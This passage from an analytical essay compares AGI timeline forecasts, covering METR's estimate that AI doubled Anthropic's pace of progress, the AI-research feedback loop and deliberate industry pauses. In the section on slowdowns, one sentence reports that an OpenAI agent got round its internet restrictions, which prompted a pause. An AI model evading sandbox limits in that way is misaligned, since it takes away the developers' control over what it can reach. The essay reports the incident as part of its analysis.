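That concession limits how much his objection counts against short forecasts, because the Automated Coder needs to be good at code, and most of its work doesn't involve the physical world. His view matters far more for forecasts about robots, or for definitions of AGI that include physical work. He did say in March that language models are "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (quoted in The News' *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). By June he was a little milder, allowing that better language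 models could be one path, though a slow one (Observer, *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race*, 2026).

Sutskever, who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, argues that evolution explains why a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve our eyesight, and he thinks he could already recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five. But evolution can't explain why people also learn mathematics and programming from far fewer examples than models need, because those skills are too new. He concludes that people have a better way of learning. This is a more serious objection to short timelines than LeCun's, because it applies to the skills at which language models do best.

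He told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. He suspects companies have made the problem worse by designing training tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on. He didn't think that increasing the scale 100 times would transform everything.

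Some readers took this to mean that progress was about to stop. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports his correction that current methods will keep bringing improvements but "something important" will still be missing. He forecast a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045. So even someone who has largely given up the strong version gives a range that starts well before 2036. Like LeCun, he has a company whose value depends on the big laboratories having missed something.

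### Work that a program can't grade

Forecasters who expect AI to get good at work that is hard to train directly, such as choosing research questions, usually rely on some version of the prediction argument. According to this argument, pretraining has already given the model a broad understanding of how research goes, and practice on tasks with checkable results teaches it to use that understanding everywhere.

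We can see how much a forecast depends on this by asking what share of progress carries over. Suppose models' 50% horizon on work a program can't grade is one hour, against 40 hours on METR's tasks. The one hour is an assumption. A one-year horizon is then 11 doublings away. If the horizon on checkable tasks keeps doubling every 3.6 months from November 2026, and each of those doublings brings a full, half or quarter doubling on the other work, these are the dates:

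| Carry-over | Months needed | One-year horizon on uncheckable work | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 39 | March 2030 | Baseline |
| Half | 79 | June 2033 | Substantial |
| A quarter | 158 | January 2040 | Decisive |

The date stays within 2036 as long as about a third of the progress carries over. A short forecast for research or management work therefore needs much less than the strong version of the belief, but it does need some progress to carry over. Otherwise, developers would have to find a way to train each kind of judgement separately, and a forecaster could not use the trend on checkable tasks to predict when they would succeed.

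There is little evidence on the actual share. METR found that models got better at designing evaluations within a year, which suggests the share isn't zero, although companies may also have trained models directly for that kind of task. The share matters less for the Automated Coder, because programs can check much of what programmers do. It matters more if the last tasks that keep human programmers employed are tasks like deciding what to build.

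## The further belief that AI speeds up its own development

In August 2026 Kokotajlo already expected recent trends to continue, was satisfied with the checks he had found on benchmark scores, and doubted that automating AI research needed a missing idea. By November he and his colleagues had moved their dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher forward to 2027. The change came mostly from evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research much more than they had thought, and none of the four beliefs accounts for it. The shortest forecasts therefore need a fifth belief, that AI's contribution to research grows faster than the research gets harder.

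### The loop and its condition

The loop has four steps:

1. Better AI makes researchers faster or does some of their tasks alone, so uplift rises.
2. Higher uplift gives a company more research effort from the same staff.
3. The extra research finds more efficient software, so the same chips yield more effective compute.
4. The company uses the gain to train a better model or to run more copies of the one it has, and uplift rises again.

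Diminishing returns weaken the loop at step 3, so it sustains itself only if step 4 adds research effort fast enough to outpace them.

Suppose AI does all of a company's research, the company has a fixed number of chips, and each doubling of software efficiency lets it run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles its monthly research effort. If the next doubling needs less than twice the total effort of the last, it takes less time, and progress accelerates. If it needs more than twice the total effort, it takes longer, and progress slows. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

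| Software doubling | Each needs 1.7x the effort of the last | Each needs 2.4x the effort of the last |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 5.1 months | 7.2 months |
| Third | 4.3 months | 8.6 months |
| Fourth | 3.7 months | 10.4 months |
| Fifth | 3.1 months | 12.4 months |
| Sixth | 2.7 months | 14.9 months |
| All six | 25 months | 60 months |

A feedback loop that fades can still save a lot of time. If research effort never grew, the six doublings in the right-hand column would take 68 years instead of five. So evidence that AI has sped up research doesn't show that the loop will sustain itself.

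The table also assumes that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done. They may get less done than that, because they share the same chips for experiments. If doubling the researchers raises output by only 1.5x, the second doubling in the left-hand column takes 1.13 times as long as the first, so that loop fades too.

*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates the returns as the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. The loop sustains itself if that number is above 1. The central estimate is 1.2, slightly above that threshold, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In the table's terms, each software doubling needs about 1.8x the effort of the last, but the figure could be anywhere from 1.2x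 to 5.7x, a range that includes both columns.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up research comes from METR's study of Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

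METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also drew on the interviews and on non-public evidence, and its overall judgement was that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

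METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of it. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure the AI Futures Project used. The same calculation gives 1.24x for METR's low figure of 1.3x and 2.6x for its high figure of 3x.

Much of the evidence for a speed-up depends on models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express lists three unreleased ones, which finished training between July and October. Earlier estimates that left out the newest of them were lower. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, put the speed-up at 1.5x or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7x. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. thezvi points out that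 someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress.

Anthropic's private estimates were close to METR's. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it found a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,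 research group says*).

In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's agreement is better evidence for the arithmetic than for the conclusion, because both organizations worked from the same internal data.

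Bot Mutiny also reports two ways METR interprets its lower estimate, the 1.4x it gets when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so that part of the recent rise is only a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison with them misleading. If the true figure is 1.4x and AI is still responsible for 80% of the speed-up, AI's own contribution would be about 1.3x. Greenblatt had expected 1.15x to 1.3x for this year, so his forecast would be about right.

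METR also gives reasons why its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently, and further automation could speed things up more. The index had at times grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish accepts that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a fair reason, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to judge the 80% figure, which is METR's least certain number and the one the fifth belief depends on most.

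### Did AI cause the speed-up?

Months before METR's study, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gave other possible reasons for Anthropic's sudden gains on benchmarks. They could be a fluke, or the company could be catching up after falling behind on the Epoch index. It might also have raised training compute by an unusual amount, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large. That would bring future gains forward without making later ones come faster. Or AI might be learning general skills for long tasks, so that its scores rise ever faster even if AI research isn't speeding up.

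METR's finding about training compute counts against the one-off increase, and a full year of fast progress makes a fluke less likely. The last explanation is still possible, because a change in method can speed up progress without any help from AI, as reasoning models did. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures and attributed this to reasoning models. METR's baseline period includes the first year of those models, so they can't easily explain a further doubling after October 2025, but some newer method could.

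Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks compute for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. He had earlier written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but became less comfortable with them as more evidence came in. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also run more experiments. If AI's share of the acceleration were 40% instead of 80%, its contribution would fall from 1.7x to about 1.4x, and the rest of the acceleration would last only as long as Anthropic could keep adding chips for experiments.

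We can check whether extra labour could plausibly have caused the speed-up. On Kwa's figures for January 2026, software supplied 63% of the growth in effective compute and hardware 37%. If hardware grew no faster than before, a 1.7x overall speed-up means that software progress sped up by (1.7 − 0.37) / 0.63, or about 2.1x. How much extra labour that takes depends on α, the exponent in Kwa's model that measures how much labour adds to research output.

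| α | Labour uplift needed for 2.1x faster software progress | Loop sustains itself on fixed chips if β is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 41x | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 12x | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.4x | 0.5 |

The last column assumes that AI labour grows in proportion to software efficiency. β measures diminishing returns, and Kwa puts it between 0.3 and 1. If α is 0.2, AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers 41 times as productive to explain the speed-up, which nobody claims. If α is 0.3, it would have to make them 12 times as productive, which matches the staff polls that METR discounted. But the loop would then sustain itself only if β were below 0.3, the bottom of Kwa's range.

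So if AI caused an acceleration of this size, that is evidence that research labour matters more than cautious models assume, which supports the fifth belief. If labour matters as little as those models assume, AI probably didn't cause most of the speed-up. METR had expected diminishing returns and the dependence on compute to make a large overall acceleration unlikely. However, the calculation treats AI only as extra labour, and an AI that chose better experiments would need a smaller uplift to produce the same effect.

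Most estimates of present uplift fall in the range where α would have to be about 0.5 or more. In a July note, Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's claim that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before, he got an uplift above 2x from coding agents alone in every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and AI may write more lines to do the same job.

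In a survey METR (2026) published in May, people felt AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by only 1.4x to 2x. They put the gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x in March 2027. Kokotajlo extrapolates uplift minus 1, which by these estimates doubled every seven months between March 2025 and March 2026 and would double every 20 months over the following year. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how far developers had misjudged their own speed in METR's earlier experiment.

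### Is the loop already sustaining itself?

METR found that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers. It saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part, but CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's caution that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. As long as people have to take part in every step, doubling the number of AI copies doesn't double the research, and AI speeds up its own development less than in the example of a company staffed only by AI.

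In September 2026, Tom Cunningham and colleagues also reported that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. This is compatible with METR's result, because feedback can roughly double the pace of progress and still fade if nothing else grows.

Naam raised a more basic objection in September. In *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?* he read OpenAI's data on its researchers' own tasks as flat, which is hard to reconcile with AI rapidly getting better at research. OpenAI's longer November series weakens this reading, but not his later point that the 80% horizon has barely moved. An agent that fails one in five short tasks still needs people to check its work, and AI research that needs people to check every step can't go faster than they do.

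Forecasts of the loop's future depend most on METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck in the next year, and thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Cotra is alarmed despite the caveats. She reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, and Mother Jones quotes her view that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". The word "naively" matters because the one-year date depends on the feedback continuing to strengthen.

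### Why the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The project had once moved its dates later over the same belief. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced its present model, the project expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. This change accounts for about two of the five years by which the median run moved later, which is only just enough to make the belief a substantial one for the project's forecasts.

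If METR is right, the new model underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's figure puts the real acceleration five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*, and they call METR's report the biggest single reason for their revision. They used several methods to work out what the new figure implied.

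| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if software gains alone can sustain the loop | Some time in 2027 |
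| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation. Under them, the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives between mid-2027 and mid-2028 as long as AI keeps improving as it has lately. The 2027 date therefore depends on the measured acceleration being real and lasting another year or so, and depends less on a self-sustaining loop than it appears to.

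The last row gives the earliest date and is the weakest evidence. The forecasters kept their old model and input ranges and threw away every run that didn't match METR's figure. The remaining runs tend to be those in which AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September, so they reach the milestone quickly. But the model had treated such runs as very unlikely, and the error may be in its equations, which the filter doesn't change. Filtering on exactly 1.7x also treats an uncertain estimate as a measurement. When the forecasters added a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the date moved later, because the two figures together imply slower growth than the November figure alone.

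The authors looked for the error in their model but reached no firm conclusion. They wrote quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and said that some mistakes were possible but very unlikely to undermine the main result.

Without the new evidence, the forecasts return to their August dates. Kokotajlo's date for the Superhuman AI Researcher moves from 2027 to the end of 2028, a minor change, and Lifland's moves from 2027 to about 2030, a substantial one. Both are still well before 2036. The belief that AI speeds up its own development matters more for later milestones, because the project expects AI researchers to advance within months from that milestone to an AI that outdoes top experts at everything.

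### Faster on the benchmarks

METR measured the acceleration on an index of well-specified tasks and is less sure how far it extends to broader and vaguer work. The fifth belief therefore depends partly on the belief that benchmarks measure real ability. If real ability is growing more slowly than the scores, the feedback loop is weaker than the 1.9x figure suggests, especially in the research that companies find hardest to automate, such as deciding what is worth trying.

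ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, a little-read forum post, tries to work out what this would do to the date. His model, which he built with Claude's help from the AI Futures Project's own, separates two skills. One is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold up in a full-size run, which a company can check and so train. The other is judging whether a better score reflects something of real value, which takes much longer to find out. The AI Futures Project has AI's research taste improve by three standard deviations, measured against human researchers, for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin keeps that rate for the first skill and cuts it to half a standard deviation for the second.

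If both skills improve at the fast rate, ronbodkin's model predicts an AI that outperforms top experts in June 2027. If the second improves at the slow rate, the date moves to February 2029. Cutting that rate to a sixth adds only 20 months because the rest of the loop keeps speeding up, which makes the slow skill improve faster too. This result depends on the fast part of the loop continuing to run while the slow part lags, and the slow rate is his own guess.

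Tadepalli notes that being superhuman at AI research is different from being superhuman at everything else. People with long timelines usually expect the second to need data from outside AI companies. This model can't settle whether they are right, because METR studied only the automation of AI research. Someone who thinks progress will stall between the two milestones can accept every number in METR's report and keep the same date for AGI.

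## Why people who share these beliefs still give different dates

If the four beliefs and the feedback belief determined the date, people who shared the same beliefs would give similar dates. Comparing forecasters is a good way to test this, because hardly any of them accept all of the beliefs or reject all of them.

Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, thinks that more computing power and data will eventually automate the whole economy. Yet in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), his median estimate for automating remote work alone was about 20 years. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts of *AI 2027*, puts the chance of AGI by 2034 at 50% in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How well does RL scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning is an expensive way to keep making progress. Steven Byrnes, who works on AGI safety, writes in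 *Foom & Doom 1* that he doesn't expect language models to scale to superintelligence.

| Forecaster | Accepts | Doubts | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Trend continuation, benchmarks as a rough guide, feedback | Whether models can learn continually or from little data | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Mostly the same | Whether his model is complete | Automated Coder | January 2030 |
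| Alexander | Trend continuation, benchmarks as a rough guide | How strong the feedback is | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Ord | Some further gains from scaling | Trend continuation after 2026, benchmarks as a guide to untested abilities | Transformative AI | 2038 |
| Erdil | General methods plus compute and data | Growth at present rates, benchmark validity, feedback from software alone | Full automation of remote work | About 2045 |
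| Byrnes | A general method will get there | That language models are that method | Superintelligence | Depends on a new kind of AI |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Views vary | Views vary | AGI, panel's definition | 2050, if before 2100 |

The dates get later as the doubts add up, but the milestone also changes in almost every row, so the table can't show how much of the difference in dates comes from beliefs.

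Alexander's date is also not independent of the two above it, so his agreement with Lifland is weak evidence that Lifland is right. He gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He argues that AI is already clever enough for most knowledge work, and that its remaining faults, such as confusion and poor handling of long tasks, are shrinking at about the rate implied by METR's time horizons. But he says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's, partly because he can't fully follow the argument that a shortage of compute won't slow software progress.

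### Slower growth

Erdil's first question is which trend to extend. No benchmark measures the ability to do every remote job, and extending the trend in labour's share of the American economy gives a century or more. He prefers Nvidia's revenue, because the company publishes it every quarter and sells chips to most of the firms that build AI. He then needs the revenue at which AI would be doing all remote work:

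1. Workers receive about 60% of American output, and jobs that people can do from home account for about 46% of wages. That comes to about $7.4 trillion a year.
2. The United States is about a quarter of the world economy, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. Other countries have fewer such jobs, so he lowers the figure to $20 trillion.
3. Remote work is fully automated when revenue reaches that level.

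Assuming no slowdown in growth, he calculated seven to eight years. But he expected a slowdown, because internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew at about a tenth of that rate. On the curve he finds most plausible, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling, so each doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the one before.

We can rerun Erdil's calculation with newer figures. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $96.2 billion, slightly more than double the year before. That is an annual rate of $385 billion, which would have to double 5.7 times to reach $20 trillion. At one doubling a year, revenue reaches $20 trillion in early 2032. If Erdil's slowdown starts now, it does so around the beginning of 2042. Someone who accepts everything in his method except the slowdown could therefore have a short timeline.

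*Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty*, a forum post comparing his case with *AI 2027*, proposed a test. If Nvidia's datacentre revenue and the big companies' AI investment had both doubled over the year by the end of 2026, that would count in favour of short timelines. The results so far are mixed. Nvidia's total revenue had doubled by the summer, but Tom's Hardware put the planned 2026 investment of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at 77% above the previous year's.

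Erdil also doubts the feedback loop, because he thinks research needs experiments and real-world data as much as it needs researchers. He gave about a 10% chance that software progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months in the next decade without much growth in the stock of chips, and conceded that his arguments were "not very strong". METR's estimate that AI made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast is far below tenfold, so it doesn't refute that forecast, but it counts against his claim that algorithmic progress wouldn't speed up substantially until AI had automated much of the economy.

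Ord's doubt is about where recent progress came from. He argues that reinforcement learning helps mostly by teaching models to use longer chains of reasoning, which means much of the gain comes with a higher cost per answer. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, he estimated that developers could scale up reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much compute as pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again. He therefore expected a small slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

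METR's time horizons grew faster in 2026. Ord had allowed for that, because results on a benchmark that ignores cost can keep rising if companies spend more on each answer. His main prediction is about 2027 and later, so nobody can check it yet.

Ord guessed that scaling might be half as important as before. By Kwa's figures, 37% of the growth in effective compute comes from compute, so halving that contribution from January 2027 would slow total growth by a little under a fifth. That would move Lifland's median for the Automated Coder from January 2030 to September 2030. If software progress slowed in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues argue, the median would move to January 2033.

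Ord's own median is 2038, but his milestone is much harder. He uses "transformative AI" to mean, roughly, AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His 80% range runs from three years to a hundred.

### A different route

Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from what he calls "brain-like AGI", a very different kind of AI from language models. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He writes that many of them agree, when asked, that important changes in method are possible, but answer every other question as if they expected none. A forecaster's numbers may therefore rest on a different belief from the one they state, and the belief behind the numbers is the one to test.

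Someone can believe that AGI requires a new kind of AI and still expect it soon. Sutton, for example, thinks language models aren't enough but hopes for far better methods within a couple of years. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that if scaling stalls, the big companies will spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have until one works, and scaling will then continue from where it stopped.

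If the search takes a few months, the yearly chance of success in the missing-idea formula is above 90%, and the delay nearly disappears. With a 10% chance a year and an idea that is certainly missing, the median in that illustration moved back by more than five years. Some history supports Alexander, since chat training and reasoning models both arrived when developers needed them. But his argument works only if the necessary idea is already among those proposals, and Benson-Tilsen argues that it isn't.

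Byrnes's claim is also about superintelligence, so it could be right even if the Automated Coder arrives in 2028. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, whether nearly full unemployment comes before or after the next kind of AI is a separate question.

### From automated coding to all remote work

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates in the table are for replacing one company's programmers. To compare them with Erdil's or Alexander's, you need the step from there to AI that can do nearly all remote work. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) goes through these stages:

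1. The Automated Coder can replace a leading developer's whole coding staff.
2. The Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the best human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments, so the company no longer needs human researchers.
3. The Superintelligent AI Researcher is further above the best human researcher than the best is above the median one, by a factor of two.
4. The Top-Expert-Dominating AI matches top human experts outside AI research too. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It needn't do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them with half of the country's AI compute.

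The model simulates only AI research, which covers stages 1 to 3. Stage 4 is about other fields, such as law and accounting, so the forecaster has to guess how far beyond the best human researcher an AI must be before it also matches top experts in those fields. The AI Futures Project calls this translation from research ability to general ability "very rough".

As a result, the forecast for general ability mostly follows the forecast for coding. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its median dates for the Automated Coder earlier by about a year and a half, and it moved its median dates for the Top-Expert-Dominating AI by about the same amount. All the new evidence it listed was about coding and AI research.

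The forecasters also adjust the length of the step by judgement. With Lifland's settings in December 2025, the model gave a 43% chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence (beyond stage 4) in under three years. He raised that to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making hardware. For the same reason, Halstead capped the time from stage 1 to stage 4 at ten, five or two years in three quarters of his runs for the AI Futures Project's August update. In a quarter of them he also set a minimum of six months, to allow for unforeseen bottlenecks.

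Lifland told AXRP that an early Automated Coder would suggest that the remaining stages will be quick too, because both would mean that new abilities need relatively little compute and software progress. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link holds, because if the Automated Coder comes late, companies will own far more chips by then and the remaining stages could go very fast.

Erdil disagrees about the order of the milestones. He argues that a researcher's job is full of messy detail that coding tests leave out, so automating AI research shouldn't be much easier than automating remote work in general. On his view, there may be no early milestone to trigger the later ones. Others accept the order but expect a longer gap between milestones. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update expected the Automated Coder earlier than Lifland did but the Top-Expert-Dominating AI later, so which of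 them has the shorter timeline depends on the milestone.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is also demanding because it requires AI to beat strong professionals on 90% of non-physical tasks, so the date depends on some of the tasks AI is worst at. Suppose time horizons on different kinds of work follow a bell curve on a log scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, which fits METR's expectation that horizons differ by several orders of magnitude. AI then needs about 4.3 more doublings to reach a given horizon on 90% of tasks than on half of them. That takes 15 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, or two and a half years if they double every seven months.

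The requirement to beat a top-tenth professional, at no more than five times the human cost, would add more time. The panel's question is also about when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it is built. But these differences probably add up to several years, while the panel's median is two decades after Lifland's. Superintelligence is a far harder milestone than the panel's AGI, and in December 2025 Lifland still thought it would probably follow the Automated Coder within three years. So the definition can't explain most of the gap, and the panel must also expect slower progress. The institute itself wrote in its 2026 report on the future of AI research that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

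### Deliberate slowdowns

Since August, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that nobody slows AI down on purpose, because it thought this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were. Metaculus and the panel forecast what will actually happen, so their dates should account for the chance of a deliberate slowdown.

That chance isn't negligible, because companies paused some of their work several times in 2026:

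- Axios reported that OpenAI had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.
- Anthropic wrote at the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.
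- In September, after an agent got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and inference with tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters. The *Five Hinge‑Questions* post had proposed a bet on whether one of the top three companies would publicly delay a frontier model by at least six months for safety reasons before January 2028. If GPT-6.1 Astra is still unreleased in April 2027, whoever bet on a delay will have a strong claim to have won. But holding back a finished model doesn't change these forecasts, because they are about when a company builds a system, whether or not it releases it.

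A complete stop delays every later milestone by as long as it lasts, so a two-week pause delays them by two weeks at most. The delay is usually shorter in practice. If AI makes a company's progress 1.7 times as fast and the company stops using its best models for research, it continues at 59% of its former pace, so a month of this sets it back about 12 days. If only one company or country stops, progress by its rivals limits the delay. For example, if every American company stopped for a year and Chinese companies, about seven months behind, kept up their pace, the first Automated Coder would arrive seven months late instead of twelve.

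Companies also keep installing chips during a pause. On Kwa's figures for January 2026, software accounts for 63% of the growth in effective compute. If all research and training stopped for a year but companies kept installing chips, progress would be delayed by about seven and a half months. To delay progress by the full length of the pause, a government would have to limit chips as well. The AI Futures Project now simulates the leading developer's training run explicitly, so it can estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development.

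A long pause matters more, even if it is unlikely. One example is Halstead's August forecast for the Automated Coder, combined with an assumed 30% chance that governments stop all progress worldwide for five years from January 2027.

| | No pause possible | 30% chance of a five-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by January 2030 | 60% | 42% |
| Chance by January 2035 | 80% | 74% |
| Median | January 2029 | About 2032 |

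The condition then shifts the median by about three years, as much as a substantial belief would, even though Halstead wouldn't have changed his mind about the technology.

### Comparing Alexander with Erdil

Alexander's median is 2034 and Erdil's is about 2045. To find out what they disagree about:

1. Move one forecast to the other's milestone.
2. Check what each assumes about regulation and pauses, and put both on the same condition.
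3. If the dates still differ, swap one belief at a time and see which swap closes the gap.

Alexander's date is for AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Erdil's is for AI that earns what remote workers now earn, which means it is doing the work. Alexander separately estimates the time between AI being able to do 90% of these jobs and AI doing even half of them, giving a 25% chance that it is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten. Adding this ten-year median to his median date for the first milestone gives 2044, so the difference in milestones explains nearly all of the gap between his date and Erdil's.

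Alexander may think automation by 2035 is less likely than Erdil does. If you interpolate linearly between Alexander's stated odds and treat the two waiting times as independent, you get a little under a 20% chance that AI does half of all knowledge work by 2035. Erdil gave about a 30% chance to a harder milestone, the full automation of remote work, by the same year.

If regulators stayed out of the way, some of the gap between Alexander's and Erdil's dates would return. Alexander blames regulation for much of the chance that adoption takes more than three years, and for almost all of the chance that it takes more than ten. Erdil's case is based on revenue and compute and hardly involves regulation. Without regulatory delays, Alexander's date for AI doing half of knowledge work might be around 2037, about eight years before Erdil's date for all remote work.

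Some of those eight years must be the difference between automating half the work and automating all of it. Different beliefs about whether current trends will continue probably explain much of the rest. Erdil expects AI to need at least as much compute as the brains of the people it replaces. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain, the brains of everyone alive perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's datacentre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹, or one two-thousandth as many. If that total doubled every year, as Nvidia's revenue recently has, it would overtake the world's brains at the end of 2035. Erdil's date is ten years later mainly because he doesn't think growth like that will last.
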